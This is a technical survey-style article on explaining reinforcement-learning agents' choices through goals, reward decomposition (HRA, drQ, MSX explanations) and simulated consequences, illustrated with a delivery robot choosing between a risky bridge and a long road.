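# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents' actions through intended outcomes and goals

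## What could count as a goal in an agent that only learned from rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Such agents can become very good at a task and remain hard to understand, because training usually produces a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make these agents understandable. It has grown quickly, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

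Part of that work tries to explain what an agent was trying to do, a question people readily ask about each other. The question is awkward for agents that learned from rewards, because usually no part of them is labeled "goal" or "belief". A goal mentioned in an explanation can come from several sources.

### States, rewards and values

A delivery robot stands at a fork. One way crosses a bridge and takes 2 steps, but with probability 0.2 the robot falls off on the second step, which ends the trip. The other way is a road that takes 5 steps, has no risk, and runs through a harmless puddle. The robot gets 10 points for a delivery, loses 10 for a fall, and loses 1 for each step.

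A *state* is the information the agent has about its situation at one moment, here the robot's position. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in that state. After each action, the agent arrives in a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers. The rewards from one trip together make up the *return*. Because falls happen by chance, the agent's task is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many trips.

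| Route | Steps | Chance of a fall | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 4 |
| Long road | 5 | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

So a robot that has learned well takes the long road, though the margin is small. If the chance of a fall dropped below 0.15, it would take the bridge instead.

Many algorithms also *discount* future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Discounting can reverse a choice. With γ = 0.9, the bridge is worth 3.5 and the long road about 2.5, so the same robot with the same rewards would take the bridge. The rest of the example uses no discounting (γ = 1).

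A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may specify one action or give each action a probability. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. At the fork, taking the bridge has a Q-value of 4 and taking the long road has 5.

The robot does not start out with these figures. Q-learning, a standard method, begins with arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

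$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received, s′ the next state, and α the learning rate, which sets how far each correction goes. The large bracket compares the old guess with a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward plus the best value available in the next state. Suppose the guess for the bridge is 3, while the guess for carrying on from the middle of the bridge is already correct, at 5. The robot steps onto the bridge and receives a reward of −1. The better-informed guess is −1 + 5 = 4, so with α = 0.1 the old guess moves from 3 to 3.1. Repeated updates bring it close to 4. The risk of falling, the penalty for each step and the reward for delivery are all combined in this one figure, and the robot never records why it came out as it did.

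### Agents that keep the policy apart from the values

A Q-learning agent compares the Q-values for its current state and takes the action with the highest value. A Deep Q-Network, as Saulières describes it, approximates these values with a neural network but chooses actions the same way. *Actor-critic* methods instead use an actor, which is the policy and outputs the action, and a critic, which estimates how much return to expect. The training procedure uses the critic to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, an engineer could delete the critic without changing how the robot drives.

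If a Q-learning robot takes the long road, "because 5 is more than 4" describes the comparison that produced the turn. For an actor-critic robot, the same sentence may be true of the two routes without describing anything that happened when the robot turned. Often the critic doesn't contain the comparison either, because it typically estimates the value of a state (5 at the fork, for a robot that always takes the long road) and has no separate number for the bridge. Explanation methods that start from Q-values therefore need an extra step before they apply to actor-critic agents, and they may then describe the critic rather than the actor, which picks the action.

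### Programs that store their goals

The question about goals has a straightforward answer for an older kind of agent. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) set out the belief-desire-intention design, with air-traffic management as their main application. Such a program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as separate components. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which it updates after each act of sensing. Its desires are the objectives it has to meet, which may conflict (land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01, land as many as possible per hour). Its intentions are the course of action it has currently settled on. Because conditions change while the program is computing, it would take too much time to reconsider everything at every step, but a program that never reconsidered would carry out plans that no longer make sense. A stored intention lets the program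 stick to a plan and reconsider it only now and then.

In most implementations, according to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), plans are ready-made sequences of actions that the agent does not compute itself. This limits what the agent can do but makes its actions easy to explain. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, describe a kitchen robot whose user asks it to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The user expects it to go to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher. Each plan in its library consists of a trigger, a context condition (what the robot must believe for the plan to apply) and a list of steps. To explain the move, their algorithm collects the context conditions from the hierarchy of plans behind the current intention, finds the first upcoming step that will change one of them,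 and reports that condition and the step. Here, it reports that the dishwasher door is closed and that the robot is going to open it.

A fork robot of this type would have a belief that the bridge is dangerous, a goal that the parcel reach the customer, and a plan that someone wrote for such cases. The robot that learned from rewards has the values 4 and 5 instead. It also has no intention in Rao and Georgeff's sense, because it checks its values again at every step and stays on the long road only because continuing has the highest value each time.

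### Why people ask for purposes

People explain behaviour by purposes even when the thing behaving plainly has no mind. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described the shapes' intentions and emotions. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes this as a sign of what people will expect from explanations of machines. He adds that people who ask why usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, such as why an agent took the long road rather than the bridge (the *foil*). Purposes are also useful to know because they stay the same when circumstances change. A driver who means to get home will take another route if the usual one is closed. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people write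 explanations of what a car did in short traffic scenes and had 382 others rate them. The more an explanation seemed to the raters to be about the car's goals or intentions, the better they rated it, and no other feature predicted the ratings as well. It made no difference whether the writers believed that the car drove itself. Raters also accepted explanations about mechanisms, since those that answered a question about what had influenced the car did as well as those that answered a question about its goal. However, when Wang and colleagues asked 33 people how useful various explanations of the kitchen robot were, the high-level goal alone averaged 1.59 out of 5, against 4.38 for the circumstances that had led to the action, presumably because someone who had given the order would already know the goal.

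### Five candidates

We could complete the sentence "The robot took the long road in order to …" by referring to any of five things: the designer's reward, the values the robot learned, the future it predicts, a pattern in its behaviour, or some structure inside its network.

The field's usual answer is the designer's reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this the reward hypothesis: the agent's goal is to maximise accumulated reward, and the reward function states that goal. Anyone with access to the code can read the reward function. But it shaped the robot during training, and a trained robot no longer uses it. The rewards can also change without changing which route is best. Doubling them all makes the routes worth 8 and 10, and the choice stays the same. Giving the robot 3 points for entering the puddle and taking away 3 for leaving also keeps the best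 policy the same. The long road is still worth 5, even though the function now rewards entering the puddle. Abel and Ho conclude that rewards have meaning only through the preferences between policies that they express. They also report a proof that no reward function of the usual kind can express some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so a designer's purpose and reward can differ before training begins.

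The learned values are better candidates for the robot's own goals, at least in a Q-learning agent, because the agent uses them to choose its actions. But a value of 5 is only an amount of expected reward and doesn't identify the outcome that would produce it. Reward decomposition is one attempt to recover that information, by learning a separate Q-value for each type of reward.

Predictions describe outcomes directly. We can use the robot's estimates, or a simulation, to list what will happen if it takes the long road: the parcel will reach the door, the robot will have used five steps, and its wheels will be wet. We now have the opposite problem, because the list is too long. Nobody would say the robot took the long road in order to wet its wheels, but to exclude that outcome on principle, we need a definition of what it means to intend one.

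One can also ignore an agent's internal workings and treat a goal as whatever best summarises and predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) describes a traditional view in AI on which observers ascribe goals to an agent to explain its behaviour, and those goals remain separable from the mechanism that produces it. One test for an intention, which Miller takes from Heider, is whether the agent tries other means when one fails. Romeo will climb a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings moving towards a magnet stop when they meet a barrier. The fork robot passes this test because, if a barrier blocks the long road, the bridge has the highest remaining value, 4, and the robot crosses it. But too many patterns fit the same behaviour. After watching the robot take the long road a hundred times,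 an observer cannot tell whether it avoids falls, seeks out puddles or always turns left.

The most demanding candidate is a structure inside the agent that works as a goal. For Abel and Ho, a goal is a representation that controls behaviour and combines with new knowledge about the world. In a test from research on animal learning, a rat learns where to find water in a maze, and then the experimenters move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, that is evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, it has a habit. Suppose, similarly, that the customer cancels all orders and deliveries earn nothing. The bridge is now worth −4 and the long road −5, but the robot's table still lists 4 and 5, so the robot sets off anyway. The updating rule above carries the change back only one step per trip, so the value at the fork stays the same until the fifth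 wasted journey, and then changes only a little. By this test the robot's small table shows a habit, even though it shows a goal by Heider's test.

Larger networks might contain something more goal-like, but whether they do is an empirical question. *General agents contain world models* (2025) deals with goal-conditioned agents, whose policy takes an explicit goal as input, along with the history so far. Even then, the input only specifies what someone asked for. Whether the policy pursues that goal depends on how it learned to use the input.

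### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

With so many candidates, many explanations of the robot's behaviour will sound right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, distinguishes two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For an agent that goes on acting, a faithful explanation must correctly describe what produces its choices, including in situations not yet seen. "It avoids falls" and "it follows wet ground" both match every trip the robot has made, but if the puddle were moved to the foot of the bridge, at most one of them would still hold. The danger of accepting a plausible but unfaithful explanation is greatest with goal misgeneralisation, where an agent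 stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded, because an explanation in terms of the designers' purpose will then sound especially natural.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot certify that an explanation is faithful, since judges who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true from the highlights about how the model decides. Even when a belief-desire-intention program prints the conditions of its own plan, which is a good start, someone still has to check that the program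 used those conditions to select the action.

They also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful. Because an explanation simplifies, it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for such a case will find one. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and over which range of situations. Researchers have not settled how to measure this. The decision process of a large network can't be inspected directly, as a table of two numbers can, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which covers language models, warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

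## Can a choice be explained by the rewards the agent trades off?

The fork robot takes the long road because that route has a value of 5 and the bridge has a value of 4. Neither number shows what the robot gains or gives up on each route. The designer wrote the reward in parts, for deliveries, falls and steps, but ordinary training adds these parts together before the agent learns from them. *Reward decomposition* keeps them separate, so the agent learns how much of each type of reward to expect. Saulières lists ten methods for explaining an action by the reward the agent is seeking, and eight of them use reward decomposition.

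### One value for each type of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, begin with a set C of reward types that mean something to a person. For the fork robot, these could be delivery, fall and time. After every step, the agent receives a vector, which is a list with one reward R_c(s,a) for each type c. It then learns a separate Q-value for each type, Q_c(s,a), which counts only the future rewards of that type under its policy π. Because averages add up, the separate values add up to the ordinary Q-value:

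$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a),\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The agent still picks the action with the highest total, so its task is the same as before. At the fork, the two totals split up like this:

| Route | Delivery | Fall | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long road | 10 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Bridge | 8 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Difference | +2 | +2 | −3 | +1 |

A Q-learning agent that stores its values in this form adds them up and acts on the total, so the explanation contains the same numbers the agent uses to choose. Whether those numbers are correct predictions depends on how the agent learned them.

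### Learning parts that describe the same policy

The separate values only add up properly if they all refer to the same policy, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot's trip starts at a depot, one step before the fork. To value that first step, the learning rule has to assume which route the robot will take once it reaches the fork. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three learning rules that all have the form

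$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big)$$

and differ only in a′, the action they assume in the next state. With no discounting, and with a robot that tries the bridge on one visit in ten during training, the first step from the depot ends up with these values:

| Rule | Route assumed at the fork | Delivery | Fall | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
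| HRA | The best one for each type separately | 10 | 0 | −3 | 7 |
| drSARSA | The one the robot takes while training | 9.8 | −0.2 | −5.7 | 3.9 |
| drQ | The best one overall | 10 | 0 | −6 | 4 |

Van Seijen and colleagues introduced the hybrid reward architecture (HRA) in 2017 to speed up learning. It updates each component as if no other type of reward existed. It therefore calculates the delivery and fall components for the long road, but the time component for the bridge. Their total of 7 would require a trip as safe as the road and as fast as the bridge, and no such trip exists. The error can also make the robot choose a worse route. If a second gate at the depot led to a safe route worth 6, an HRA robot would still walk to the fork, because 7 is more than 6, and earn 4. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that an HRA policy can perform arbitrarily badly even after unlimited training.

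Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a design in which several subagents, each with its own reward function, report Q-values to an arbitrator that picks the action with the highest sum. They found that the whole agent behaves suboptimally if each subagent runs Q-learning on its own reward, but optimally if each runs Sarsa, a method that learns from the action the agent takes next.

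drSARSA applies their solution to reward types. Its components are consistent with one another, but the policy they describe includes exploration, the random actions that a learning agent takes to find out what they lead to. Engineers usually switch exploration off after training. The fall value of −0.2 would then suggest some risk for a robot that never goes near the bridge. Exploring less during training would shrink this error, but an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

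drQ, or decomposed reward Q-learning, first adds up the components in the next state to find the best action overall, and then uses that action to update every component. Since the long road is best at the fork, even the time component has to count its five steps. Kok and Vlassis had devised this update in 2004 for teams of agents, without settling whether it converges. Juozapaitis and colleagues reinterpreted the agents as reward types and proved that, with probability 1, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

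The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on its update being a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between the current values and the correct ones. The update for a single drQ component isn't a contraction early in training, because a small change in another component can switch the best overall action and make this component's target jump. But the drQ updates for all reward types add up to the ordinary Q-learning update, so the total converges as usual. Once the total is accurate enough, the best action in each state stops changing (unless two actions tie exactly). From then on, each component's update is a contraction, because it estimates that component's share of the reward under a fixed policy.

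The theorem assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and that the values are stored in a table. For larger problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues use the same rule with neural networks and call the result drDQN, but the proof doesn't apply to it.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) still uses HRA, after a test in a highway-driving environment found that HRA agents learn about as well as agents without decomposed rewards. An agent can pass this test even if its components describe different policies.

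### From a list of differences to the reasons that matter

To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, we can subtract the components for the foil from those for the chosen action. This is the *reward difference explanation* (RDX):

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)\quad\text{for each type } c$$

The RDX for the long road against the bridge is the bottom row of the first table: delivery +2, fall +2, time −3. Any reward the two actions share cancels out, so a 100-point bonus for finishing the day, due on either route, would dominate the raw values but not appear in the RDX.

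Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) introduced the RDX in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, which covers programs in which the programmer leaves certain choices to reinforcement learning. In one example, an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning may strike. Each of the eight fruit locations is a reward type, and lightning is the ninth, so comparing two moves produces a list of up to nine differences. To shorten the list, they proposed the *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which keeps only as many advantages as it takes to outweigh all the disadvantages.

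Juozapaitis and colleagues define it in two halves. Let d be the combined size of all the negative differences. The positive half is the smallest set of types whose differences add up to more than d:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)>d$$

One can find the set by adding the positive differences, largest first, until the sum exceeds d. At the fork, d is 3. Delivery contributes only 2, so the set must also include fall, which brings the sum to 4.

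The negative half explains why the positive half can't be any smaller. Let v be the sum of the differences in MSX⁺ without its smallest member, which is 4 − 2 = 2 at the fork. Then

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)>v$$

The time difference has size 3, which is more than 2, so the negative half consists of time alone. In words, the robot takes the long road because it expects to gain more from deliveries and lose less to falls, and neither advantage alone would make up for the three extra steps. If an action is better for every reward type, both halves are empty because there is no disadvantage to outweigh.

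At the fork, the MSX contains all three reward types, so it saves the user no reading. It did save reading in Erwig and colleagues' fruit example. When the agent moved right rather than up, three fruits together worth 0.22 outweighed four disadvantages totalling 0.20. When it moved right rather than left, one fruit worth 0.14 outweighed losses of about 0.12. A single type was enough for the vast majority of pairs of moves under the optimal policy, though Erwig and colleagues had built the grid for the purpose.

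Khan, Poupart and Black had used the name "minimal sufficient explanation" in 2009 for planners with a perfect model of their environment. According to Erwig and colleagues, the 2009 version has to show that an action is better than all the alternatives at once, which often takes many more reasons, and it treats practically every state as its own source of reward. It also assumes the worst possible value for any reason it leaves out. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the values the agent predicts, because its preference depends on them.

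### What the components brought to light

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the method in two environments, with RL practitioners as the intended users. In *Cliffworld*, an agent moves over a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. The agent loses 10 points at a cliff and gains 10 for gold, 1 for one treasure and 15 for the other. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The grid is small enough for the researchers to compute the correct components exactly and compare them with the learned ones.

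Over five runs, drDQN and the neural version of drSARSA found the best policy, and their components ended up with almost no error. HRA failed at the task, and its components stayed far from the true values of its own policy. In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent moved right into a wall and kept doing so until time ran out, although one step up would have earned it the treasure. The total values didn't explain this, but the components showed that the agent predicted about the same treasure reward for every move, plus some gold for every move except up. The gold component had learned that the agent could still fetch the gold from among the cliffs after bumping into the wall, whereas taking the treasure would end the episode. The treasure component had learned that the treasure would still be there later. Each prediction was true of some policy, but not of the agent's own, which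 collected neither reward.

In *Lunar Lander*, the agent controls a simulated spacecraft that can fire its main engine, fire either of two side engines or do nothing. A safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and using fuel also loses points. Designers add *shaping rewards* to guide learning before the agent has ever succeeded. Here they depend on the craft's angle, speed, distance from the landing pad and leg contact with the ground. The drDQN and drSARSA agents learned to land, but the HRA agent learned to crash. Its RDX shortly before a crash showed that it preferred to do nothing because it expected this to save fuel and reduce the penalties for speed and instability.

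The crash penalty mattered surprisingly little even in agents that landed well. Near the pad, where one would expect the danger of a crash to matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty had hardly any effect, and Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same at most other decision points. They regard this as a warning, because a designer ultimately cares about landings rather than shaping rewards. But the result may be less worrying than it looks. A Q-value is calculated as if the agent follows its policy after the action, and a competent policy can make up for one idle moment. The chance of a crash may therefore be nearly the same whether the agent fires the engine or idles, while the shaping rewards differ at once. If so, the small crash difference would be little evidence of how the agent would act if a crash were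 truly at stake.

The components also revealed a training error that would be very hard to spot in a single total. The HRA agent had learned large positive values for reward types that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the networks' weights. Early in training, Adam could push a value slightly above zero, and the error grew because later updates build on earlier values.

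### Agents with a separate actor

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extend the method to actor-critic agents. They give the critic one output for each reward type, train each output on its own reward, and use the sum of the outputs to improve the actor. Their main example is soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. They treat this bonus as another reward type.

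The simple version performed clearly worse than ordinary SAC. One reason was that SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. If the program picks the lower estimate separately for each component, the total is too low. Taking all the components from the critic with the lower total works better. MacGlashan and colleagues also added a technique that keeps progress on one component from undoing progress on another. With both changes, the decomposed agent did slightly better overall than SAC across eight environments, so the extra information need not reduce performance.

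An RDX compares two actions, but a robot that sets the exact force of each motor has infinitely many to choose from. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure the *influence* of each type, which is how much the next improvement to the chosen action would change if that type were missing:

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\big\rVert$$

Here Q_¬i is the total without type i, ∇ₐ is the slope of a value as the action varies, and λ is a step size. The two totals differ only by type i, so its influence measures how steeply that component changes around the chosen action. A type that brings in the same large reward whatever the agent does has no influence.

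They applied this to a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls and, over ten training runs, again found that the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. This supports the earlier result with a different algorithm and a different measure, but influence also concerns a single step, so the milder explanation remains possible. The predicted crash penalty also hovered around zero and sometimes rose above it, which is impossible for a penalty. Forcing it to stay negative made the predictions easier to read and did not change the agent's performance.

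The components were most useful for repairing agents. One lander's predictions of the landing reward flattened just before the end because the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and nothing the agent can observe changes during that wait. Once the agent could observe how long it had been at rest, its predictions improved. In another environment, a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, which can leave the robot stuck standing still. MacGlashan and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.01 at first and raised it to 1 during training, and the robots made more progress early on.

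All of this describes the critic, which trains the actor but doesn't choose the actions. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the link between the two is weaker for methods that improve the actor from the returns it actually collects. They also warn that the components hold only for the agent's current policy. Doubling the weight of time at the fork changes the totals to 2 for the bridge and 0 for the long road, which correctly ranks the bridge higher. Until the robot learns again, however, the stored values at the depot are still based on taking the long road.

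### Who names the types, and what the names change

Someone has to divide the reward into types before training, and the division affects the explanation even when it doesn't affect behaviour. If the designer of the fork robot had combined delivery and fall into one type called "outcome of the trip", that type's difference would be +4, and the positive half of the MSX would contain one reason instead of two.

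A worse case arises when the robot earns 3 points for entering the puddle and loses 3 for leaving it. If both count as one reward type, they cancel out and the puddle contributes nothing to the choice. Splitting them into two types adds an advantage of 3 and a disadvantage of 3. The disadvantages then total 6, and it takes all three advantages to outweigh them. The robot's behavior hasn't changed and every number is correct, but the explanation lists entering the puddle first because it is the largest advantage, even though the puddle makes no difference to the choice.

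A program could find the types itself if it had a criterion for a good division. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one by Grimm and Singh, who call a division meaningful if the agent can obtain each part of the reward without collecting the others along the way. Delivery and time at the fork would fail this test, because every delivery takes steps. The parts that a program finds also have no names. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a program to divide the reward in the video game *Gopher*, in which a farmer earns points for hitting a gopher and for filling its holes. They then had to check by hand which part was the reward for hitting the gopher.

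If the reward types are sensible, we can also test how much each one matters by removing it. *Strategy Masking* (2025) hides selected components from an agent when it chooses its action, to steer it away from unwanted behaviour. If we hide the time component from the fork robot, the long road wins by 10 to 6. If we hide the fall component, the bridge wins by 6 to 5. The second result confirms that the long road depends on the fall penalty, as the MSX implied.

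### What the numbers leave open

Even correct components can be hard to interpret without knowing what the agent will do next. In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit two places, one on its left and one on its right, with an obstacle on the left. In the middle, the agent slightly preferred to go right, and its obstacle values were very low. An observer could conclude that it was heading for the right-hand place, or that it would take one step and then turn back towards the obstacle. When the researchers changed the agent's input to show that it had already visited the right-hand place, the obstacle values rose noticeably, although the agent had not moved.

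Rietz and colleagues address this by adding a second level of control, which picks a target location and passes it to the level that drives. The explanation can then show the target beside the reward components. When the obstacle was between the agent and its target, the agent took a detour, and the components showed that it gave up some progress to avoid the obstacle penalty. When the target was on the other side, the same penalty hardly mattered. This approach helps where several routes are equally good. However, Rietz and colleagues designed both the levels and the reward types by hand, and they didn't test the explanations on users.

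They also point out that a small penalty value can mean either that the agent has learned to avoid the penalty or that it hasn't learned the penalty exists. The fork robot's fall value of 0 for the long road could come from a thousand safe trips or from a table that started at zero. Success at the task doesn't show which is true. In their experiments, the driving level's values kept changing drastically long after the agent's success rate had reached almost 100%, so the explanation would have depended on when they stopped training.

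Components don't show which part of the situation an action responds to, either. In *Gopher*, Lu and colleagues highlighted the areas of the screen that most affected the value for filling holes, but this highlighted the scoreboard, which changes as a result of success. They then trained masks that keep only the parts of the image needed to predict each type of reward, with as little overlap between types as possible. The masks picked out the farmer and the gopher much more clearly, but they evidently removed some things that the agent used. When the agent saw only what the masks kept, it chose the same action as before in about 85% of cases in *Gopher* and 66% in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the rewards depend on each other.

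In robotics, the choice of actions matters as much as the choice of reward types, because few users want an explanation of each small joint movement. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), the robot chooses a point in a camera image at which to act. A network gives every pixel a value for each reward type, and the robot acts at the pixel with the highest sum. A user can then compare two places on the table by their values for each reward type. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) draws the value for each reward type as a "reward bar" and tests these bars on people.

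A bar shows how much reward the agent expects but not which event will bring it. The fork robot's advantages of +2 for delivery and +2 for fall both come from the same event, because a robot that falls off the bridge gets the penalty and also fails to deliver the parcel, yet they look like two separate reasons. If the robot had parcels for two customers, one delivery bar would cover both, and a user couldn't tell which customer it meant to visit first. Erwig and colleagues avoided this by making every fruit its own type, which works for eight fruits but not for all the addresses in a city. A bar also adds up rewards from different times. Towers and colleagues, whose 2024 method Saulières describes, train an agent to predict its next several rewards one by one. For the long road, this list would show five small losses and 10 points on the last step, but a user would still have to work out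 that the 10 points were for delivering the parcel.

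## Can an action be explained by simulating its consequences?

We can find out which event will bring a reward by running the robot's policy forward from the fork in a simulator and noting what happens on the way, such as reaching a puddle, falling or arriving at the customer's door. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) take this approach in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. They also simulate the behaviour the user had in mind, and explain the agent's choice by the difference between the two sets of consequences.

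The simulator needs a *transition model*, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. If the designers have no such model, they can train one alongside the agent.

### Naming what happens

In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, some traps and a monster. The agent's state consists of its coordinates and the contents of the neighbouring squares, and traps and the monster carry the same large penalty. Neither the states nor the rewards would mean much to a user, so van der Waa and colleagues add two translations. One turns each state into a list of concepts that are true or false, such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". The other gives the probability that an action will lead to a named outcome, such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap. Both can consist of classifiers, small programs that each learn to recognise one concept while the agent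 explores.

The designer chooses the concepts and marks each outcome as good or bad. These choices affect only the wording of the explanation, because the agent still learns from the original states and rewards. For the fork robot, the outcomes could be "delivered", "fallen" and "wet wheels". If the designer forgot "fallen", no explanation could include the main danger of the bridge.

### From a question to a foil policy

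Users may ask about a whole course of action, for example why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. One could force the agent to do exactly that, but the simulation would then no longer show how this agent behaves. So van der Waa and colleagues leave the agent's way of choosing actions alone and change its values:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

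Here Q_t is the learned Q-value, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions in the user's question. An agent that chooses by the sum Q_f follows the *foil policy*. If the user asks the fork robot "why not the bridge?", the bonus for the bridge must be more than 1, because the bridge is worth 4 and the other route is worth 5. A bonus of 1.1 raises the bridge's value to 5.1, and the simulated robot crosses it.

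The agent learns Q_I in the simulator from a special reward (γ again stands for the discount factor):

$$R_I(s_i,a_f)=\frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\,e^{-(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma)^2}\,\big[R(s_i,a_f)-R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon)$$

In this formula, a_f is the action the user asked about and a_t is the learned one. The exponential term shrinks the bonus as the simulated state s_i gets further from s_t, the state in which the user asked the question. The bonus is almost zero at a distance of 3σ, so the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. The margin ε sets how strongly the agent prefers the foil action. If the discount factor γ_f is 0, the agent must take that action whenever it is close to s_t. If γ_f is near 1, the agent may take a different action when this lets it take more of the requested actions later.

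The bracket is puzzling because it compares immediate rewards. The first step loses 1 point on either route, so the bracket is 0 at the fork and the bridge would get no bonus. The stated aim is to give the foil action the higher value, so the bracket would have to contain the difference between the Q-values, 5 − 4. With ε = 0.1, that gives the bonus of 1.1.

### Reporting the difference

The program now simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, translates the results and fills in a template. The text gives the action the agent will mostly perform, the situations it will meet, and the good and bad outcomes this will cause. To contrast the policies, it can list the consequences that only the agent's own policy leads to, or those that exactly one of the two policies leads to.

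Where chance plays a part, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at every step, or else working out the whole set of possible paths. At the fork, this decision determines whether the explanation makes sense:

| Simulation | Long road | Bridge | Only on the road | Only on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable trip | Delivered, wet wheels | Delivered | Wet wheels | Nothing |
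| All possible trips | Delivered, wet wheels | Delivered (80%), fallen (20%) | Wet wheels | Fallen |

The robot stays on the bridge with probability 0.8, so the most probable trip across it contains no fall. If the program considers only the most probable trips, a user who asks why the robot avoids the bridge will learn only that the long road makes its wheels wet. The explanation will include the fall only if the program considers all possible trips and also lists the outcomes unique to the foil, which is crossing the bridge. Even then, someone has to recognise that the robot is avoiding the fall and that the wet wheels are a side effect.

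In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid with the monster. Participants picked the explanation that better helped them understand the agent, then said which properties had guided their choice. They preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey did not test whether these explanations improved understanding, since participants never had to predict what the agent would do. The grid was also so simple that the best next step was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem pointless.

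### A single outcome with a probability

A shorter explanation could state only how likely the agent is to succeed. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposes sentences of the form "this action gives an 85% chance of success, compared to 38% for that one" and compares three ways to obtain the percentages.

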